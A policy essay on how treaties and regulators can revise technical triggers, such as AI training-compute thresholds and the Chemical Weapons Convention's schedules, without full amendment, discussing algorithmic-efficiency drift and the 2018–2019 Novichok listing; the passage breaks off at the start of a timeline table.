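# Updating compute thresholds and controlled-technology lists without treaty amendment

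## Technical triggers and the slowness of treaty amendment

A technical trigger is a measurable condition, such as a number or an item on a list, that decides whether a legal rule applies. Laws and agreements about dangerous technology depend heavily on triggers because exporters, companies and officials need to know in advance which rules apply. Sarin is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the convention's strictest controls apply to it. A missile that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km falls in the most tightly controlled category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile exports. Computer chips have a trigger based on speed, and AI models have one based on the amount of computation used to train them.

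The US measure of chip performance, total processing performance or TPP, multiplies the operations a chip performs each second, counted in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, one of the levels at which the US export rules of October 2023 require a licence. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines carry out while training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a trigger set on that total. EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Together, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they would reach this threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

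Triggers tend to sit in control lists or treaty annexes. A control list names the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, often because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), an unofficial copy of that treaty, Annex II puts 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium in Category I, amounts between 500 g and 2 kg in Category II, and smaller amounts down to 15 g in Category III. Annex I sets out how states must protect each category. Category III material stored during an international shipment needs only an area with controlled access, while Category I material also needs a physical barrier, guards and checks on the trustworthiness of everyone who enters.

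The annexes to this convention are as hard to amend as its articles. Article 15 makes them an integral part of the treaty, and Article 20, the only amendment clause, has no lighter procedure for them. If physicists concluded that the 2 kg threshold should be 1.5 kg, the parties would have to go through the full treaty amendment procedure to change it.

### Ordinary amendment, step by step

Article 20 is a fairly typical amendment clause. A state party sends its proposal to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's documents. Here the depositary is the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who circulates the proposal. The parties hold a conference only if a majority of them ask for one, and adopting the amendment there requires the support of two thirds of all parties, counting those absent. Adoption alone does not bind any state. The text then goes to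 each government for ratification, the state's formal consent to be bound, which in many countries requires a parliamentary vote and sometimes new legislation. Thirty days after two thirds of the parties have deposited their ratifications, the amendment enters into force for those states. It enters into force for each later state on the day that state deposits its ratification.

The parties have used this clause to widen the convention from nuclear material in international transport to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. According to the IAEA Director General's report *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), several states first raised the matter in 1999. An expert meeting concluded in May 2001 that there was a clear need to strengthen the regime. A second group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003 to draft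 possible changes but did not agree on all of them. Austria and 24 other states put forward a formal proposal in July 2004. By January 2005 a majority had asked for a conference, which adopted the amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005.

The amendment then had to be ratified. In the United States, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' report to the full chamber, *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008), is dated September 2008, more than three years after the conference. By the time the amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, 102 of 152 parties had joined it (IAEA, 2016). The process took close to seventeen years from first suggestion to legal force, including almost eleven years after the negotiators had finished. Disagreement at the conference cannot explain those eleven years, since the text passed by consensus. The amendment required a good deal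 of governments, including new criminal offences and duties at their own power plants, so changing only a number might have been faster, though the shipping record discussed below gives little reason to count on that.

Some of the delay arose because the number of ratifications required grew as new states joined the convention. In January 2005, 55 states made up a majority of the parties, so there were at most 109 parties, and 73 ratifications would have been enough. Eleven years later, the requirement had risen to 102. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, calls this the "moving target" approach. Where a treaty is silent, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, counts acceptances against the number of parties at the time of acceptance. The handbook recommends using the number of parties at the date of adoption instead. States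 that wanted an amendment to take effect quickly have gone further. The 1999 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, had its own entry-into-force clause, which required only twenty ratifications.

Even after an amendment enters into force, it ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, so two sets of rules can operate under one treaty. The IAEA acknowledged that many countries would still be outside the nuclear amendment after it entered into force, and decided to keep using the convention's old title until every party had accepted the new text. The UN handbook describes a 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. Read literally, the amendment would have given the committee ten members for some states and eighteen for others, so the parties treated it as binding on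 all of them. A split threshold is less absurd than a split committee, but it complicates trade between states with different thresholds and gives companies a reason to prefer the state with the older number.

### Four questions to ask of any procedure

A procedure for updating thresholds or lists without treaty amendment needs to specify who may propose a change, who examines the proposal, who decides and by what rule, when the change binds, and whether a state can opt out of it.

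Any party to the nuclear convention may propose an amendment. Article 20 does not assign anyone to examine the proposal before the amendment conference, which is why the Director General had to assemble expert groups to do so. Two thirds of the parties must adopt the amendment there, and each state then decides for itself whether to ratify it. The amendment takes effect thirty days after enough states have ratified it, but it binds only those that have, so a state can opt out by doing nothing.

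Counting a government's inaction as refusal causes most of the harm, because it records many refusals that nobody intended. Most governments that fail to ratify a technical amendment probably don't oppose it. They are busy, or the amendment is waiting for a slot in the parliamentary calendar.

### Tacit approval

Under tacit approval, a change takes effect unless states object before a deadline. Later drafters usually have the shipping model in mind, which was developed because the older procedure failed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives the history in *Conventions*, an overview of its treaties. Its older conventions usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. As membership grew, amending a convention often took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Governments adopted amendments to the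 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, so in 1974 governments had to write a new convention to bring the amendments into effect.

On 15 October 1971 the assembly of the IMO, then called IMCO, had asked two committees to draft proposals by its next session for a revision procedure "more in keeping with the development of technological advances and social needs" (IMCO, 1971). The same day, governments adopted an amendment on tanks to the 1954 convention on oil pollution. IMO's register entry for the amendment, *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971), still lists it as not yet in force.

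Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, the Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment to the technical annex and sets a date for its acceptance, by default two years away and never less than one. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless objections have come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The tonnage test protects the few states that register most of the ships. A government that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, even if too few others object to block it.

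IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. Resolutions printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) suggest a wider range. New tests for lifejackets, adopted in May 2014, took effect in January 2016, after 19 months. Rules on lifeboat maintenance, adopted in May 2016, took effect in January 2020, after 43 months, because the committee chose a late date. These amendments contain the kind of technical detail that becomes outdated in a treaty. One change from 2017 requires parts of a lifeboat's launching gear to withstand a test load of at least 2.2 times the maximum working load, and it became binding without any state having to ratify it.

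How well tacit approval works depends heavily on how many objections it takes to block a change. Under the 1958 agreement on motor vehicle parts, as quoted in the United Nations handbook, a single objection within three months from any state applying the affected regulation is enough. This is still faster than waiting for ratifications, but it gives each of those states a veto.

### Votes, consensus and delegation

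Under a vote with an opt-out, states that object to an adopted change can stay out of it but cannot block it for others. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants uses this procedure for Annexes A, B and C, which list the chemicals it controls. The parties adopt a change by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote, and a state that cannot accept it has one year to say so. The change then binds all the other parties. Under SOLAS, by contrast, enough objections block an amendment for everyone. The drawback of the opt-out is that states can end up with different obligations, as they do under ordinary amendment, although here a state has to act to stay out of a change.

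Supplier regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, have no treaty to amend. They are informal groups of exporting states that agree on a common control list and apply it through their own licensing laws. Members propose changes, technical experts from member governments examine them, and the members decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. Changes do not need ratification, but the list has no legal force of its own, and a change applies to exporters only when national authorities rewrite their regulations.

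In delegated rulemaking, which takes place within a single legal system, the legislature sets the purpose of a law and lets an executive body adjust certain details. In the EU, the European Commission can change non-essential parts of a law through a delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects. The Commission can revise the 10^25 FLOP threshold this way. An American agency can move even faster with an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before or while the public comments on it. The agency proposes, examines and decides on the rule, and outsiders can mostly only argue for corrections afterwards. No member state or company can opt out, but neither instrument binds any other government.

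### Why purpose and detail travel separately

All of these routes work only if a treaty's purpose can be distinguished from its technical detail. The distinction protects states' consent. The UN handbook notes a general reluctance among states to be bound by amendments they have not accepted, and a parliament that ratifies a treaty wants to know what it is agreeing to. It will more readily let others adjust a figure later if the obligation behind the figure stays the same. Drafters therefore limit which parts can be changed this way. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, for instance, restricts its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters.

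The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets out separate procedures for amendments and technical changes in a single article. An amendment needs a conference, a majority of all parties with no vote against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. For administrative or technical changes to certain annexes and parts of the treaty's protocol, any party may send a proposal to the Director-General of the treaty's organization, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change passes, and it normally binds all parties 180 days after they receive notice. The whole process takes about fourteen months if every step uses the full time allowed. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of parties.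 The treaty has never entered into force, so the procedure remains untested in practice.

The Executive Council must examine, among other things, whether a proposal really is technical, and the drafters had good reason to require this. Raising the plutonium threshold in the nuclear convention from 2 kg to 20 kg would change one figure in a table, but it would exempt a large class of shipments from the strictest protection requirements. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is a similarly small edit, and it could exempt most of the developers the law was written to cover.

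## How a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Leaving a compute threshold unchanged also changes whom the law covers. Legislators define the threshold as a number of operations, but they choose that number based on what models of that size can do or how few companies can afford to train them, and both soon change.

### Why the number drifts

Developers keep learning to reach the same performance with less computation. Part of the gain comes from better algorithms, such as the transformer, a network design that displaced the older LSTM, and part from cleaner and better-chosen training data. Researchers express the gain as g, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants an international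 halt to the development of superintelligence. It says the standard reference is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who put g at about 3. The 2024 estimate is now dated, since it uses data from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

Training budgets are growing too. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026.

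A model's performance can improve without a bigger pre-training run. Developers can train the model further after pre-training, which is called post-training, and whoever runs it can let it compute for longer on each question. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training is still part of training, but computation during use, called inference, is usually left out of the total compared with the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing threshold rules, found none that attaches a duty to inference compute.

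A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for several Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 97.3% and 71.5% for R1 itself. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of R1's output can be enough for this training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP on top of its pre-training, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The method has limits, since the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch AI guesses that,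 across a broad set of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

### The arithmetic of holding capability constant

Suppose a capability takes T operations to train today, and the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability takes T/g^t operations, so a threshold set at T must fall to the same level to keep covering it. At g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must drop to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If legislators leave it at 10^25, a model trained with just under that threshold will by then have capabilities that take about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train today.

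The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), gives a similar answer. It pools four measurements into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, which makes g equal to e^0.92, or about 2.5, and the threshold after three years 6.3 × 10^23. The agreement is partly accidental. Tadepalli was asking whether AI could accelerate its own development, and so gave half the weight to the falling cost of running a model at a fixed score, which is not the quantity needed by a regulator who counts training compute.

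Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it combined the trends at different capability levels. It forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end. It used an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, and found a factor of about 1.6 a year with the model's size and the data held constant.

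| Estimate | What it measures | g per year | Where 10^25 FLOP must be after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, half of it inference | 2.5 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, best guess | 10 | 10^22 |
| MIRI | Forecast, post-training included | 20 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

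The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, which is a wide range to leave to an agency's discretion. Some of the spread is noise, because many studies fit a line through the few models that reached a given capability level with record-low compute, and so few points can produce absurd slopes. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from this pair gives an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

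Studies of released models usually leave out the compute that went into a distilled model's teacher, so they count distillation as an efficiency gain. Anyone who lowers the threshold using a high g from such a study, and then lowers it again to allow for distillation, is counting the same effect twice.

The value of g may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain at 22,000-fold, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds,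 dividing 10^25 by a g measured on very large runs sets the threshold too low, because the smaller runs it would then catch have gained less. That remains uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

Progress also varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score attainable at each level of pre-training compute, then checked the estimates against later models. The estimates remained accurate on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. No single revised threshold will therefore hold every ability constant. Still, every estimate in the table is above 1, so a threshold meant to track capability almost certainly needs to be revised downward.

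### The pull in the other direction

A rule meant to catch only the most advanced models needs a threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs. At fivefold growth a year, the threshold would have to rise by a factor of 5^3 = 125 over three years, from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a moving cutoff for statistical purposes. It counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so the cutoff rises as larger models come out.

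The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly. In a list with text from mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list included a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco as well as OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Only two entries had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26.

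Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) gave a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure fell to about 10 with slower investment and rose to about 80 with faster investment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a great many models.

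Correcting a threshold for efficiency gains lowers it by a factor of g each year, while correcting it for growing budgets raises it by a factor of b. If both corrected thresholds start at the same number, they differ by a factor of (g × b)^t after t years. With g = 3 and b = 5, that factor is 15^3, or 3,375, after three years.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep anyone from training a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because such a model is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train. If the rule is meant to make a few leading companies test and report on systems whose abilities nobody yet knows, the threshold should rise, or the regulator will spend its time on ordinary products. The EU's debate about raising its threshold is partly a disagreement about purpose. A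 legislature that wants to achieve both aims needs two triggers. If it hasn't decided which aim it wants, its agency has no way to judge whether a revision is good.

Regulators cannot keep raising or lowering a compute threshold indefinitely. Raising it eventually exempts models that are still dangerous though no longer the largest, and lowering it eventually makes it hard to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, clusters too small to monitor become sufficient, and that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. A threshold also has to stay high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by mistake, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

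### Whether compute should be the trigger at all

Compute has lasted as a trigger largely because a developer has to book chips for a training run and can work out the total compute before the run starts. As MIRI argues, capability itself would be a better trigger, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that EU developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, which would not work for a trigger based on test scores.

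Outsiders can also check compute, at least roughly. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, by Barnett's figures, and installations of that size are hard to hide. The alternatives look harder to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who found a model's architecture hard to quantify and knew of no standard way to measure the quality of its data.

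Training compute predicts a language model's capability much better at the frontier than below it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Among models from the same developer, with release period taken into account, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach one modest benchmark score fell 50-fold over the period.

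A fixed threshold therefore becomes less useful over time than the drift formula implies. When adopted, it may sit near the frontier, where compute is a good proxy for a model's abilities. As training budgets grow, the same threshold falls among mid-sized models, where it covers a large, inefficient model but not a small, well-made one with the same abilities.

In a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Sara Hooker called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Heim and Koessler accept much of this but would still use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

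Hooker's objection seems stronger against hard-coding a threshold than against using compute as the measure. If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to notify someone and run tests, catching a harmless model has minor consequences, and the tests can correct the mistake. The same mistake is far more serious if crossing the threshold triggers a ban. But even a threshold used only as a filter misses dangerous models that fall below it. *Beyond Training* lists four ways developers can stay below a threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

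Inference compute is the hardest of these to include in a threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance, because developers can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa. But customers decide how long a model runs, so no one can know before training whether a model will cross an inference threshold, as they can with a training threshold. Still, Barnett argues that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, it may be possible only on large clusters that are already monitored.

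### What to count

Even for training alone, two honest people can calculate different totals. Erben and colleagues, who call for standard methods, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 29 days. The other uses the model's size and training data, with a rule of six operations per parameter per token, so 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Complex architectures make such estimates harder.

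When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator who relied on them would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

People also disagree about where one model ends and the next begins. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. If a law counted each released version separately, many more models would exceed the same threshold. The problem is most awkward with distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Leaving out the original model's compute would let a developer reproduce much of a frontier model's ability while staying far below the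 threshold, but including it would put a student who fine-tunes a small model on a frontier chatbot's answers above 10^25 FLOP.

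## Chemical Weapons Convention: changing the schedules when no state objects

Regulators will have to change any training-compute threshold they set, however they count compute, so a treaty has to give somebody the authority to revise it. The test-ban treaty's procedure for technical changes has never been used. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same procedure, and between 2018 and 2020 its 193 parties used it for the first time to change the lists of chemicals. They added a group of Novichok nerve agents, developed in the Soviet Union, to the convention's strictest list after an attacker used one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

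### What the schedules decide

The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or as ingredients for making them, called precursors. Chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 could also serve as weapons but have considerable peaceful uses, and those on Schedule 3 are common in industry. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), gives the selection criteria as toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare, and commercial utility.

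A chemical's schedule determines what its holders must declare and which sites inspectors may visit. But the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the agent used in England was an illegal weapon in 2018 even though it was on no schedule. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, reprinted the annex in its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

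Listing a chemical adds oversight. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the duties that come with Schedule 1. A state that runs a small production facility for such a chemical must give the OPCW a detailed description of the plant and its location. It must also report laboratories that hold the chemical for medical research or work on protection, and declare each year what they plan to do with it. Inspectors then visit these sites. Laboratories are exempt if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

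### Two routes in one article

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets one procedure for amendments and an easier one for technical changes. A conference to consider an amendment meets only if a third of the parties ask for it. The voting and ratification rules are the same as in the test-ban treaty, so one negative vote at the conference defeats the amendment.

Under paragraph 4, changes to the annexes can take the easier route if they concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". Some parts of the annexes are excluded however technical the proposal, notably the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals take the easier route. That annex also contains the guidelines on what belongs in each schedule, so the parties could in principle change those guidelines by the same procedure they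 use to list a chemical.

Under paragraph 5, any party may send a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW's staff, who passes it to all the other parties. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving it to work out all its possible consequences for the convention. The Executive Council, 41 member states that the full membership elects for two-year terms, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. Under Article VIII, the Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, which means 28 votes.

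The Council's recommendation then goes to every party, which starts another 90-day period. If no party objects in that time, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or reject the proposal. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, where each party has one vote. The Conference must first seek consensus. If it finds none, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach one. If that fails, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

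An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period. Paragraph 5 contains no opt-out. In practice, the OPCW has counted both the Director-General's 60 days and the Council's 90 from the day the proposal arrived. An unopposed change therefore takes 360 days: 90 for the Council, 90 for states to object, and 180 before the change takes effect. It would take 420 days if the Council's period began only after the Director-General's ended.

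A single objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention thus prevents a change from being adopted by silence and forces all the parties to consider it openly. To block the change at that stage, the objecting state needs more than a third of the votes on its side. If it loses, the change binds it like everyone else. Parties accepted that risk when they ratified the convention, which is presumably why the drafters limited this procedure to technical matters. Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, by contrast, one objection is enough to block a change, while under SOLAS an objection has no blocking effect unless enough other states also object.

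### From Salisbury to two proposals

On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, from one of several families of nerve agents developed in a Soviet weapons programme. In nearby Amesbury that June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists with the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle, and she died in July. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement.

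Within weeks, governments were discussing changes to the schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute by Kelle, a former OPCW official, traces the first mention to Guatemala, which asked on 4 April whether the incident might lead to the use of Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia urged the Director-General to prepare a draft decision on changes. Kelle points out that these states had not fully appreciated that the procedure starts only when a party submits a formal proposal. The Director-General asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to review new types of nerve agent. The board found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it examined, and in July it recommended that states consider changing the schedules.

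The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the Salisbury attack. It defined two families of Novichoks very broadly. Each definition describes a fixed core with four variable parts, each of which can be a carbon chain of up to ten atoms. Kelle calculates how many molecules fit, starting from the 879 possible chains. Two of the parts can also be a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two are attached to the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter and they allow 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 pairs. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives about 3 × 10^11 molecules. The definitions also include rings and salts, which remove any upper limit.

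Russia responded with its own five-part proposal, which the OPCW received on 30 November. Two parts covered the same families as the joint proposal but allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms, so together they included just seven compounds. The third part was one additional Novichok. The fourth was two families of carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group of fourteen compounds called formaldoximes, which some publications had labelled Novichoks, though Kelle found no evidence to support the label.

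The two sides disagreed about how broad an entry should be. In *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom*, Stewart (2019) warned that Russia's narrow definitions risked creating loopholes for close relatives of the Salisbury agent. Russia objected that the joint proposal was both too narrow and too broad. A spokesman told TASS that it did not cover the entire range of agents, and critics also pointed out that some of the billions of molecules it did cover might not be very toxic.

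Britain seems to have had the stronger argument, since a weapons maker can add a carbon atom to a molecule far faster than the parties can add the new compound to the schedules. Broad entries are harder to apply in practice, however. Kelle notes that a chemist can readily tell whether a molecule fits a family description, but that most officials who apply the lists are not chemists and would need software that the parties have yet to accept.

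### Two recommendations and two objections

The Council took up the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day period. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the Council met for just over two and a half hours and recommended adoption by consensus, though Russia disassociated itself from the consensus. Russia could not have blocked the recommendation alone, because the other members could have reached the required 28 votes without it. It lost nothing by letting the decision pass, because any party may object afterwards, regardless of what it did in the Council.

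The Council considered Russia's proposal on 25 February. In the OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019), the Director-General told the Council that nobody had asked to change the schedules before these two proposals, and that adopting Russia's would not significantly increase the number of inspections. The OPCW's staff had concluded that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, but raised no such objection to the other four elements. Stewart accepted those four and rejected the formaldoximes, arguing that industry depends on consistent use of the criteria. The European Union (2019) also encouraged the Council to agree on the first four.

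The Council could have recommended a shorter list that day if Russia had agreed to remove the formaldoximes. Russia refused, according to a Canadian diplomat cited in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), and the Council rejected the whole package. The Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes".

On 9 April 2019, with about five days left to object, Russia objected to the Council's recommendation of the joint proposal. The same day, Burundi objected to the Council's rejection of Russia's own proposal. Article XV lets any party object to a rejection as well as to an approval, so Burundi's objection had as much legal effect as Russia's. Without it, the rejection would have stood, and Russia would have had to submit a new proposal and wait through the deadlines again. Instead, both proposals went to the Conference, where each needed consensus or two thirds of the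 vote.

### The trade

On 30 April, Russia proposed that the four governments merge the two texts into a compromise. The sponsors of the joint proposal declined and insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. By September, Costanzi and Koblentz write, Russia had recognised that the formaldoximes would not win support, and it submitted a modified proposal without them. It then asked the Conference, in the OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019), to treat the two proposals as "a package", and attached a consolidated list.

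On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Richard Guthrie's daily reports, collected in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), describe the adoption as taking seconds, with no delegation asking to speak and spontaneous applause. The chair brought down the gavel once for two legally separate decisions. The sponsors got the separate texts they wanted, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) for their proposal and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) for Russia's, and Russia was assured that their proposal would not pass without its own.

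The possibility of a vote probably did much to produce this consensus. In the same week, Russia and China opposed the OPCW's budget. The 24-hour delay brought no agreement, and the budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with 84 needed. The Novichok listing had wider support than the budget, so its sponsors could expect to win a vote, while Russia could not expect to win one for the formaldoximes. The sponsors also had reason to avoid a vote, because a contested June 2018 decision empowering the OPCW to identify users of chemical weapons had left the membership split. Under a unanimity rule, Russia could have held out for the formaldoximes without risk.

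Russia's objection won it additions to the schedule. The final Schedule 1 has four new entries. Two are the broad families from the joint proposal, which absorbed Russia's seven compounds. The other two, the additional Novichok and the carbamates, come from Russia's proposal alone, although Stewart had observed that the carbamates had nothing to do with Salisbury. The parties therefore added more than the Council had recommended. They bargained over what to add and how to present it, but left out the one group that the OPCW's staff had assessed unfavourably. This is a single case, but the evaluation seems to have limited what the politicians could trade.

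Also, no large industry had a reason to lobby its government to object, because the Scientific Advisory Board had found no market for the Novichok-type families it reviewed. Moving a widely used industrial chemical to a stricter schedule would probably meet more resistance, and a change to a compute threshold is more like that case.

### How long it took

| Date | Step | Days since the joint proposal |
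|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three governments submit the joint proposal | 0 |
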